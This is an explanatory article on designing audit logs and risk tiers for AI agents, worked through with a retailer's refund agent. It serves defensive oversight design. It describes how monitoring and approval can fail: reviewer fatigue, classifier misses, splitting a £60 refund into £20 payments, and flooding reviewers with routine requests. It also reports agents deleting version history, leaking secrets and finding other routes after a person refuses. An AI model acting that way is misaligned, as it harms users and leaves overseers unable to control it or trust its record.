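# Logging low-risk AI agent actions so that they can be audited later

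## What is logged, and what the log is for

An AI agent is an AI model that can use software tools as well as produce text. It can read a file, send an email or pay out money. Each request to a tool is a tool call, and the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for it is the operator. Most agent actions are minor, and operators often let these run without checking them first. Instead, software records each one. If someone later disputes an action, the record is often the main evidence, so it matters what the record contains and who could have altered it.

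Definitions of "agent" vary. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world, towards long-term goals, with little human intervention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it act. The simpler definition suits a log because software can record tool calls.

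In the same study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' systems and rated the vast majority low-risk; only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a human involved somehow, which is a much weaker condition than a person approving each call. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These figures need some caution because Claude itself did the rating and Anthropic could see little of what customers had built around the model. The sample was also uneven, with nearly half the calls coming from software engineering and a few percent at most from customer service.

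### The path of a small refund

A retailer's customer-service agent might make 10,000 refund decisions a day and be allowed to pay up to £20 each time without approval. Spending one minute reviewing each decision would take about 21 staff working eight-hour shifts. The retailer has to weigh that cost against the agent's potential payouts, which are at most £200,000 a day under its limit. No single payment matters much, but a repeated mistake does. An agent that misreads one line of the returns policy may get hundreds of refunds wrong in a morning, each too small for anyone to notice.

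A log of payments alone would miss the refusals among the 10,000 decisions, and a customer who got nothing is more likely to complain than one who got £14.

The £20 limit is the boundary of a risk tier, which determines whether an action runs at once, waits for a check or does not run at all. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a bank. Reversible, low-stakes actions run automatically, people review intermediate cases afterwards, a person must approve anything above a threshold beforehand, and the agent may not take some actions at all. The system logs every decision, whatever its tier. The paper leaves calibrating the thresholds to future work, so a retailer would have to set its own.

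Suppose a customer writes that a £14 mug arrived cracked. The agent makes one tool call to look up the order, then proposes another to refund the £14. Software between the agent and the payment system matches the proposal to a rule. Because the amount is under £20, the refund falls in the tier of actions that run immediately. The match depends only on the action's type and size, not on whether the mug was cracked or whether the customer has made many similar claims recently. Investigating those questions before paying would be prior validation, in which a person or another program checks a particular action before it runs. The operator has decided that a £14 refund does not warrant it.

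The payment system pays, and the recorder, the software that writes action records, stores what the agent asked for, what the rule allowed and what happened. An auditor may pull the record in a sample next month, or the customer may write again to say that the money never came, but most of the 10,000 records from that day will go unread until the retailer deletes them.

The log should also record how each action is sorted into a tier. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a design for security teams in which the main agent picks the tier for each action, and the audit log records the choice and the reason for it. Actions in the lowest tier need no approval. If the agent wrongly puts a serious action there, no approver sees it, and a later reader would have to find the mistake in the logged reason.

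### Who asks afterwards

The customer wants to know why one refund was £8 and not £14. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that an affected person should see only the action that involved them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy open to them. A manager at the retailer is less interested in a single refund than in why refunds doubled on Tuesday, and whether the rise began when the supplier updated the model or when somebody edited the returns policy.

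To check whether the agent kept to the rules, an auditor needs to know which versions of the policy and the model were running, and where a person overrode the system. Some regulators also want reasons for decisions. According to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a consumer credit lender must be able to reconstruct the principal reasons for an outcome from the audit trail, in a form it can disclose to the consumer. A regulator is unlikely to require this for each decision about a £14 mug, but might well ask whether the agent turns down some groups of customers more often than others.

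A court may be the last to examine the records, perhaps years later. It will want to know who was responsible and whether anyone could have changed the records in the meantime. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cautions that even complete records do not settle what a person who approved an action understood or intended, or who is legally responsible for it.

All of these people except the manager are outside the team that runs the agent, and they have to rely on a record that the operator keeps. The operator often has a stake in what they find.

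### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which discussions of agent logs tend to conflate. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility where it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from the evidence and reaching a verdict.

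A retailer can have any of these without the others it needs. If it keeps excellent records and nobody opens them, its agent is auditable but has not been audited. If a diligent auditor checks the records every month but they omit the amount of each payment, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent respected the £20 limit. Nian and colleagues call a rule undecidable when the record lacks a field needed to tell whether the agent followed it. Keeping more records does not help if they also omit the amount.

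Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by their definitions of the two words. The more substantive part is the five conditions they set for an auditable system, which roughly cover what happened, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also mean less by accountability than most people do. Most people would say that a retailer had been accountable only once it had paid the customer what it owed and corrected the rule, and a log doesn't make either of those happen.

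A system that blocks bad actions before they happen still needs a log. Nian and colleagues argue that blocked actions need an explanation and allowed ones need a trace. Blocking is even less of a substitute for logging when actions are low-risk, because the operator has chosen not to examine them. The limit stops a £25 refund but allows a £15 refund to someone whose parcel arrived in perfect order. The operator can discover that mistake only afterwards, if at all.

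Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of this kind on a deployed system, and their supporting experiments all use tools they built themselves. The claim that auditability is practical for a working business depends partly on those experiments, though the distinctions do not.

### A debugging log and an audit record

Nearly all software already writes a log for debugging, but that log is not adequate for an audit. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) explains why by comparing who reads each record. A developer reads a debugging log during an incident, and its entries contain whatever the programmer thought worth printing at that point in the code. An auditor, regulator or incident responder reads an audit record, possibly long afterwards and with access to only part of the system, and has to work out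 what the agent did and on whose authority.

For the cracked mug refund, a debugging log might contain one line with the time, the name of the payment tool, a success code and a response time of 412 milliseconds. That is enough for a developer investigating a slow payment service, but an auditor can't learn from it how much the retailer paid, for which order, or under which version of the refund rule.

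Tallam derives four requirements from this difference of readers:

- Every audit record follows the same schema, so that an auditor can search and compare records across the whole system.
- The system produces one record per decision by design, and does not depend on a programmer having remembered to add a line.
- Cryptographic binding makes later changes detectable. Hash chains, in which each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it, are a common method.
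- Someone who holds only some of the records can still put limits on what the system may have done.

On this view, an ordinary log stream labeled "compliance" is not an audit trail. Tallam describes this labeling as the dominant practice.

Some of the four requirements are more urgent for a retailer than others. A common schema takes little work and is useful from the first week. The ability to reason from partial records matters most where work passes between several agents and organisations, so a retailer with one agent and one payment provider can probably manage without it. The promise of one record per decision needs the most care, since it covers only decisions that pass through the recording system. If a refund reaches the payment provider by another route, it will be missing from a log that looks complete. Zhao makes the same point about logs in general, noting that an event nobody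 recorded can't be found from any field in any record.

There is some evidence from practice of a gap between the two kinds of record. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* reports that most agent frameworks produce logs adequate for debugging. It also reports that in a live deployment under financial regulation, none of them produced on its own a record of each decision that could support the explanation a lender owes a rejected applicant, so that layer had to be added. Lending carries stricter duties than refunds do, so the shortfall for a retailer should be smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

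### What "conformance log" means

A conformance log is a set of action records detailed enough for an auditor to decide afterwards whether each action followed the rules in force at the time. If the retailer raises its limit for refunds without approval to £30 in June, a £25 refund that the agent paid without approval in May was still a breach, but an auditor can see this only if the records show which rule applied in May.

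The term is descriptive and does not name a settled standard, though several people are trying to write one. An architecture draft at the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, says that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events without consistently representing what the user intended or what authority the agent had. Sharif (2026) proposed a standard logging format there in March, in a version of *Agent Audit Trail* that expired on 29 September. Mih (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, uses "conformance" in a related sense, to mean whether records from different parties agree with one another and support the auditor's conclusion. These are all working documents, so an operator who follows one today may have to change formats later.

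Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, a class that probably excludes a shop's refund agent, to allow the automatic recording of events. As Zhao observes, it does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Zhao proposes that anyone who wants a claim checked must first name the policy, the scope, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them. "Our agent follows the refund policy" does not meet this requirement. "Every refund the agent paid without approval in March was £20 or less, under version 3 of the refund rule, according to the action records and the payment provider's ledger" comes much closer, and the retailer can work out from it what to log.

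### How much detail

In an early paper on the idea, Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed activity logs, which record certain inputs and outputs of an agent, as one of three ways to make agents more visible to the people who govern them. The other two were agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. The logs would help investigators trace the cause of a harm and tie it to particular choices. The paper left open how much to record. A log might hold only summaries or samples of an agent's behaviour, or all of it in detail, but a more detailed log costs more, takes more work to analyse and poses a greater risk to privacy.

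As one option, the paper suggests that a log could record only actions above a certain degree of significance, but a £14 refund would fall below most thresholds. The paper also warns of diffuse harms, which are hard to observe in any single case and show up mainly in aggregate. A refund agent that is slightly too harsh on one group of customers does this kind of harm. This is the reason to log small actions individually, and it seems stronger than the case for a threshold wherever the agent makes the same decision thousands of times a day.

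By 2026, guidance had moved from offering options to setting out principles. That May, an international scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore produced a consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, that lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning. Organisations that deploy agents should adapt the logging to their own circumstances and protect it from tampering. If a retailer buys its refund agent from a supplier, the supplier's choices limit what the log can hold, so the retailer should ask about them before signing the contract.

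## Deciding which actions may run with only a log

Logging an action takes very few resources, but checking it beforehand takes staff or computing time and keeps the customer waiting. Whether to check a kind of action beforehand depends mostly on whether the losses prevented would outweigh the added work and delay.

Let p be the chance that an action is faulty, L the loss if it goes through, and R the part of that loss that the operator can recover afterwards. Without a check, the operator should expect to lose p × (L − R) on each action. A reviewer stops only some of the faults. If d is the catch rate, the share of faults that the reviewer notices, and c is the cost of one check, then prior validation pays when

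p × d × (L − R) > c

Suppose that 0.5% of the retailer's refunds are wrong, that a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and that each check costs £0.20, or about a minute of someone's time at £12 an hour. The retailer loses at most £20 on a wrong refund, and R is close to zero because hardly any retailer would pursue a customer for £20. Checking one refund then saves 0.005 × 0.6 × £20, or £0.06, which is less than a third of the cost of the check. By the same calculation, checking a £2,000 refund saves £6, thirty times the cost. Checks break even for refunds of about £67, so a limit of £20 leaves some room for bad estimates.

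The retailer will need that margin for error, especially in its estimate of p. If a careful review of 1,000 refunds finds five wrong ones, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, a check would still save only £0.14.

The log affects R because an operator recovers nothing from a fault that nobody finds. If the retailer could reverse every wrong payment but notices only one in ten, R is a tenth of L. The log can raise R only if somebody reads it, for example to look up a case after a customer complains. An operator who lets actions run because they are reversible therefore also has to find the ones that need reversing.

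### How well people check

A catch rate of 60% is close to what Yan (2026) measured in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

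Yan's participants took 142 seconds on average to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. The retailer probably still shouldn't check every £20 refund, because its checks would take longer. The participants only had to read a short description of each action, while deciding whether a mug really arrived cracked means opening a photograph and an order history. If a check did take eight seconds, it would cost less than £0.03 at £12 an hour, and the retailer should check every refund.

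The participants also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required, a cost that the simple formula leaves out. With f as the share of sound actions that the check stops and F as the cost of each wrong stop, the condition becomes

p × d × (L − R) > c + (1 − p) × f × F

Faults are rare, so the new term can be large. Among 10,000 refunds with 50 faulty ones, a reviewer with these error rates would stop 30 of the faulty refunds and nearly 590 sound ones. If each wrongly stopped refund costs the retailer £1 to sort out, that cancels almost the whole saving, even before counting the reviewer's pay.

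Eighteen decisions are also too few to tire anyone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most prompts concern safe commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read plans more closely than permission prompts.

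To test this directly, the company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether an action may run, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

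Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The testers had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The test setting is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5% than the overall rate, because the setting was the same early and late in a session.

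The retailer's calculation depends heavily on the catch rate. The figures below again assume that 0.5% of refunds are wrong and that the retailer recovers nothing.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Saving from checking a £20 refund | Loss above which a £0.20 check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, 18 actions | 59.6% | £0.060 | £67 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | £0.014 | £294 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | £0.005 | £800 |

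Someone who spends a minute on each refund has handled 50 prompts before the first hour is over. If refund reviewers tire as the testers did, a human check on a £500 refund would not be worth its cost for most of the day. That doesn't make the refund safe to run with only a log, because the expected loss is still £2.50 each time. The formula shows only that a tired reviewer is a poor way to reduce that loss. The retailer would be better off finding a more effective check or lowering the agent's limit.

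Independent evidence on approval supports the same conclusion, though most of it is weaker. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code that the agent writes, so developers who were careful with code were not much more careful with approvals. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% versus 43%). Because heavier users may hear of more problems, the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained.

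These are self-reports from people who chose to take part, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, approved fewer actions of several risky kinds without checking them, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at. Only 20% of the whole sample reported logging or auditing agent actions, so actions approved without checking often weren't audited later either.

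If a retailer's managers approve 97% of refunds between £20 and £50, that rate supports letting those refunds run with just a log only if someone has gone back and confirmed that the approved refunds were right. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

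### How existing tier schemes draw the line

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit where the agent could act, 15 asked for approval while it ran, and 14 accepted written policies. None relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Claude Code has since moved closer to this. Its classifier has been on by default for most subscribers since August, with a person as the fallback.

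Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the three tiers behind this arrangement:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run at once. So do actions that match a user's own standing rules, except rules broad enough to let any code run.
- File edits inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them afterwards through version control, the system that keeps earlier versions of the code.
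- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and file operations outside the project.

If the user can inspect and undo a project edit, R is nearly as large as L, so a check would save little even if the agent often makes mistakes. In line with this reasoning, Anthropic omits even a lightweight automated check on these edits, to avoid delaying routine coding.

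The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning. In Anthropic's figures from March 2026, based on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff, the filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

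In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that a command was dangerous but wrongly took something the user had said as permission for it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a code submission has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says that the classifier does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and its August announcement still advises users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

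An automated check changes the retailer's calculation because c is much smaller. A classifier that caught 83% of wrong refunds would save £0.083 on each £20 refund, so it would be worth running at a penny a call. But the retailer can't assume that catch rate. Anthropic's classifier judges whether the user authorised the action, and it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it couldn't tell whether the mug was cracked. Simpler programs can confirm, at almost no cost, that the order exists and that nobody has already refunded it. Checks like these should run on every refund, and only refunds that pass them should be eligible for the log-only tier.

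*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* draws its lines by severity, confidence and reversibility:

| Tier | Typical actions | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookups, summaries, reversible additions of context | Nothing |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible containment, draft notices to regulators | An analyst countersigns |
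| 3 | Severe, hard-to-reverse or customer-affecting actions | A named person approves and records a justification |

In its worked example, the agent finds an email that probably impersonates a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its own confidence as 0.71, and proposes to hold the payment and draft a notice to the regulator. It could reverse both steps, but the finding still goes to tier 2, and the work stops until an analyst countersigns. Writing to the agent's long-term memory also requires at least tier 2, because a false entry there would influence later decisions. The design is sensible in principle but has not yet been tested in operation.

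A retailer could not use this table unchanged. Refunds affect customers, so every refund, even for a £14 mug, would need a named approver. That rule is practical for the bank's security team because it handles few such actions and each may be very costly. The retailer can use the same categories, but it has to set the boundaries from its own values of p, L and c.

Some designs let users set the tiers. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decisions. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than participants who were asked to approve or reject each action.

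### Actions in the wrong tier

The cost argument assumes that each action is in the right tier, and version control shows how that assumption can fail. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Some agents that were free to act inside a project had overwritten credential files, changed the editor's security settings or discarded work not yet saved to version control. Version control also skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive, and an agent can delete the stored history itself. Where the reports made recoverability clear, 31% of the harm was easy to undo, 29% took substantial effort and 40% was permanent. People seldom write a public report about a mistake they fixed in a minute, so these shares must overstate the danger of a typical edit, but they are still good evidence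 that R varies widely within a single type of action.

Reasonable people will also disagree about where an action belongs. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language models play reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. Their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Because the reviewers were models, their agreement is only a rough guide to how far people would differ.

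Software that sorts actions also makes errors. Yan built a program that classified tools from their descriptions, then simulated rules forbidding whole categories of action. The program let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The program had made the remaining errors with confidence, so no rule about uncertain cases could catch them.

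An operator can limit the damage by moving actions to a higher tier when there is evidence of trouble. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Similarly, if staff reverse three refunds for the same product in one day, the retailer could require approval for further refunds on it until someone has looked into the cause.

Moving an action into the lower tier needs more care than moving it out. Wang and colleagues observe that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that no principled mechanism narrows it again. A simple remedy would be to put an expiry date on every such permission, so that someone has to decide again whether the action belongs in the lower tier.

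### One fault repeated many times

The formula uses an average value of p, but an agent that misreads the returns policy can repeat the same error across many refunds. If each wrong refund loses the retailer £20 and the agent handles 10,000 refunds a day, a misreading that raises the error rate from 0.5% to 3% increases the daily loss from £1,000 to £6,000.

At the higher rate, checking each refund would save £0.36 and cost £0.20, so refunds no longer belong in the log-only tier. But the retailer assigned the tier when p was 0.5%, and no single £20 refund gives any sign that p has changed. A person approving refunds one at a time might miss the change too, particularly if they read the policy the same way the agent does.

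A cumulative limit deals with this better than a review of each case. The retailer caps the total the agent may pay for a group of refunds, and payments beyond the cap need approval. Suppose refunds for goods that arrived damaged normally come to £2,000 a day, the cap is £3,000, and the whole £6,000 fault falls in this group. At a steady pace, the agent reaches the cap after nine hours, when the fault has cost £2,250. The drawback is that customers with damaged goods then wait longer, but only until someone finds the cause.

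The groups have to be narrow, because an extra £6,000 stands out against £2,000 of damage claims but could look like an ordinary busy day in a total of £150,000. Separate caps by reason, product and customer would each catch different faults. None of them would catch a fault that makes the agent refuse valid claims, because refusals lower the total. The retailer needs an alert on the refusal rate to catch that.

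*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) extends the idea to all of an organisation's agents. It proposes a risk budget, B, which caps the expected number of tasks that break a rule across all agents running at a given time. The aim is to get as much useful work done as the budget permits, since blocking all work would satisfy any budget. The proposal is conceptual and is not supported by experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with a vendor, Kyvvu.

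A budget for expected faults also gives little information about how those faults cluster. An average of 50 wrong refunds a day could mean 50 scattered errors every day, or 1,000 errors every twentieth day and none in between. A misread policy produces the clustered pattern, so the retailer needs caps on what the agent has actually paid as well as a budget for expected faults.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

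An agent with a £20 limit might pay a £60 claim in three payments of £20. Each payment falls within the lowest tier, so a check on the amount would pass all three. Kaptein and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which an agent reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Either step may be routine, but together they can leak confidential data.

Human approval doesn't reliably solve this, because the person usually sees only the step they are asked to approve. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the steps before the request may already contain a violation, and that an attacker can steer an agent to the approval point through harmless steps.

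One proposal is to use rules that take account of what the agent has already done. The system keeps a short running summary of each task, including the most sensitive data the agent has read, whether a person has approved anything, and how many steps the agent has taken. Before the next action, each rule uses this summary to score the chance of a violation from 0 to 1. Under the proposed rule against data leaks, an action that sends nothing outside scores 0. An external email's score is the highest sensitivity of the data read so far, divided by the maximum on the scale. If the most sensitive data the agent has read is a customer record rated 3 out of 5, the email scores 0.6. The operator can require approval for any score above 0.5, which would include this email.

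For the retailer, the equivalent rule would add the proposed refund to everything the agent has already paid on the order, then compare the total with the limit. The second £20 payment on the £60 claim would then go to a person.

Some combinations involve more than one agent. For example, an agent at a financial firm might read about a pending deal and then delegate work to one on the trading side, without either exceeding its permissions. A rule can stop this only if both agents' actions feed into a shared summary. Kaptein and colleagues also require every rule to give the same score for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

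Sequence rules only catch combinations that an operator has thought of in advance, such as split payments or reading followed by sending. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a related problem that is harder to write a rule for. Agents can stay within every permission and still go beyond what the user intended, and they tend to look for another way to reach the same result when a person denies a request.

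### Harm that nobody can undo

Logging suits actions that an operator can correct later. If an agent leaks a password or deletes the only copy of a file, the operator can't correct it, so R is zero in every case, however good the records are. The formula accounts for this only if the operator recognizes that R is zero. Reading is easy to misjudge because it changes nothing, but once an agent has read a secret, the operator can't undo it. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues studied.

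For some of these actions, the operator should not rely on approval. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. For example, a retailer might prohibit changes to the bank account that receives a refund.

In other cases the operator can make an action reversible by delaying its effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user commits them. Reading a sensitive file can't be reversed this way, so the system asks the user first. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. On 112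 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and interrupted the user less.

A retailer can do much the same by sending its refunds to the payment provider in one batch each night. Staff can cancel a wrong refund at no loss until the batch leaves, which raises R from almost nothing to the full £20 for any fault found that day. The customer waits a few hours longer for the money. An email to a customer could also be delayed by a few minutes, but a live chat reply could not.

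### How many actions to promote

Cumulative limits, sequence rules and promotion after repeated trouble all send more actions to human reviewers, who make more mistakes as they tire. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When that number was 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw every action, and 42% got through if the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. When it was 50, the best result came from sending 72% of actions to the reviewer, which let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw every action.

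This result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, and Turan presents it as a model to be tested on people. The percentages depend on a small and deliberately difficult set of actions, so 64% is not a suitable target for a retailer. However, the direction of the result matches the decline that Anthropic measured in its testers, and it suggests treating a reviewer's attention as a fixed daily supply. Anyone able to generate many routine requests could deliberately exhaust that supply.

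If one staff member can carefully review 100 refunds a day, they should review those with the highest p × (L − R), which will often be large refunds and refunds for products with recent reversals. If a cap trips in a busy category, that person could receive hundreds of refunds an hour and would soon be approving them with little scrutiny. The agent should instead stop paying refunds in that category until someone has found the fault.

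## What each record must contain

An auditor usually opens a refund record with a specific question, such as whether the agent stayed within its £20 limit, and the operator can use such questions to decide which fields to record. To answer this one, the auditor will need the refund amount, anything the agent had already paid on the same order, the limit in force that day, and whether a person approved the payment. The operator has to choose the fields before the agent starts work, because information that wasn't recorded or preserved elsewhere can't be recovered later.

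Nian and colleagues derive their five conditions for an auditable system in much the same way, starting from the verdict an audit should produce. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the log, and they call these properties the five dimensions of auditability.

| Dimension | What the auditor has to establish | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Action coverage: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity: the average share of the necessary fields in each logged action |
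| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Phase coverage: the share of the stages of the work that appear in the log. Gap burden: the number of steps, or the time, in the missing stages |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied | The share of rules that the auditor can decide. The delay between a violation and its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility. The average length of chain recovered |
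| Evidence integrity | Whether to trust the record | The level of protection: none, append-only, hash chain or signature. The time it takes to verify |

If a log has an entry for every refund but each entry gives only the name of the payment tool, action coverage is 100% and record fidelity is close to zero. Responsibility is scored on whether the log records the complete chain, which for a refund runs from the payment provider back through the payment tool and the agent to the customer. A log that names only the agent in each entry therefore scores zero on responsibility.

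The operator sets a minimum for each of the main measures (a maximum for gap burden), and a log that meets them all counts as auditable. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set these thresholds. For the share of decidable rules, a retailer could list the few rules it cares about and require all of them to be decidable, since a score of 95% would not be enough if the missing 5% included the £20 limit.

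Nian and colleagues argue informally that five dimensions are enough, but that number depends on how they define a verdict. For example, their verdict covers compliance but not repair, so none of the dimensions requires a field on how to reverse the action. An operator that lets an agent issue refunds because it can reverse them still needs that field.

### Conditions logged with the action

The idea that a log entry should contain its own justification is about two decades old. *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system for parties that share data but have no common software they trust to block misuse. The system allows every action, but an auditor may later require whoever acted to justify it. A log-only risk tier works on the same principle.

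In their logic, a logged action has three parts:

(action, conditions, obligations)

The conditions are facts that held at the time of the action, and the obligations are things the person had to do in return. In one example, a rule lets people aged 21 or over drink alcohol if they pay $10. The entry for drinking a beer contains a record of that action, certified facts that the drinker is old enough and that beer is alcoholic, and a reference to the separate entry for the $10 payment.

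To pass an audit, an agent must prove that a rule permitted its action, and the proof may use only the conditions and obligations logged with that action. If the agent never logged the action, the proof cannot use any. This matters most for conditions that expire. Cederquist and colleagues describe a rule that permits an action only between 4 and 4.30 p.m. on one day. An agent that acted at 4.15 without logging it complied with the rule but cannot prove it afterwards.

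Refunds also depend on facts that change. Between March and May, a customer's account may lose its good standing, and the retailer may correct the price on the order. An auditor who looks these facts up in May will judge a March refund by the wrong ones unless the record preserves them as they stood in March.

The paper also gives a strategy that passes every audit. Before acting, the agent checks that the rules allow the action. It then carries out and logs any obligation, and logs the action with every condition it depends on. The guarantee assumes that a trustworthy source certifies the conditions and that the log is secure. For a refund, the delivery date should therefore come from the order system, not from the agent's account.

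### A record for one £18 refund

Suppose that on 4 March 2026 a customer reports that a glass jug arrived broken, and the agent refunds the £18 it cost. The retailer applies its £20 limit to the whole order, so that the agent cannot split a larger claim, and it sends refunds to the payment provider in a nightly batch. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and case | Record 48213, case 9077 |
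| Identities and delegation chain | Customer account 55120 → refund agent 3 → payment tool → payment provider |
| Request | Customer's message of 10:40, asking for a refund on a jug that arrived broken |
| Inputs relied on | Order 77104, read at 10:41:07 (jug £18, delivered 2 March, card ending 4417); photo 12; returns policy, version 7 |
| Exact arguments | Refund £18.00 on order 77104, item 2, to card ending 4417 |
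| Earlier activity on the order | Refunded so far: £0. Refused attempts: none |
| Risk tier and reason | Runs at once, because the total on the order stays at or below £20 |
| Rule and decision | Refund rule, version 3: allowed |
| Permission in force | Payment credential with a limit of £20 per order, valid from 5 January to 30 June |
| Human approval | None |
| Model and configuration | Model version 4.2, prompt version 12, deployment 31 |
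| Time (UTC) | Proposed 10:41:09, allowed 10:41:09, queued 10:41:10 |
| Result | In the 23:00 batch; the provider's confirmation follows in a later record for case 9077 |
| How to undo | Cancel before 23:00; no practical way afterwards |

Each record must include version numbers for the agent's inputs, because an agent can follow its instructions correctly and still use the wrong document. *AGL-1*, by the independent researcher Sure (2026), describes a customer-support agent that retrieves a superseded policy and may then behave exactly as instructed. An auditor can find that fault only if the record shows which version the agent read. *AGL-1* recommends recording at least the search query, who made it, the identifier and version of each source, and whether the system allowed, denied or redacted the source, with a reason code.

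The rule and the permission have separate fields because they can differ. The refund rule sets the £20 limit, but the credential determines what the payment system would have let the agent do. If someone had left the credential's limit at £500, the £18 refund would still comply with the rule, but the auditor would want to know about the higher limit. A 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argued that a policy of minimal permissions does not prove that the agent had minimal permissions at the time of an incident.

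### Four rules and the fields they need

Suppose that the retailer has four rules for refunds:

- **Limit:** without a person's approval, the agent refunds at most £20 in total on an order.
- **Window:** the agent refunds an item only within 30 days of delivery.
- **Card:** the money goes only to the card that paid for the order.
- **Retry:** after a refused refund, any later refund on the same order needs a person's approval.

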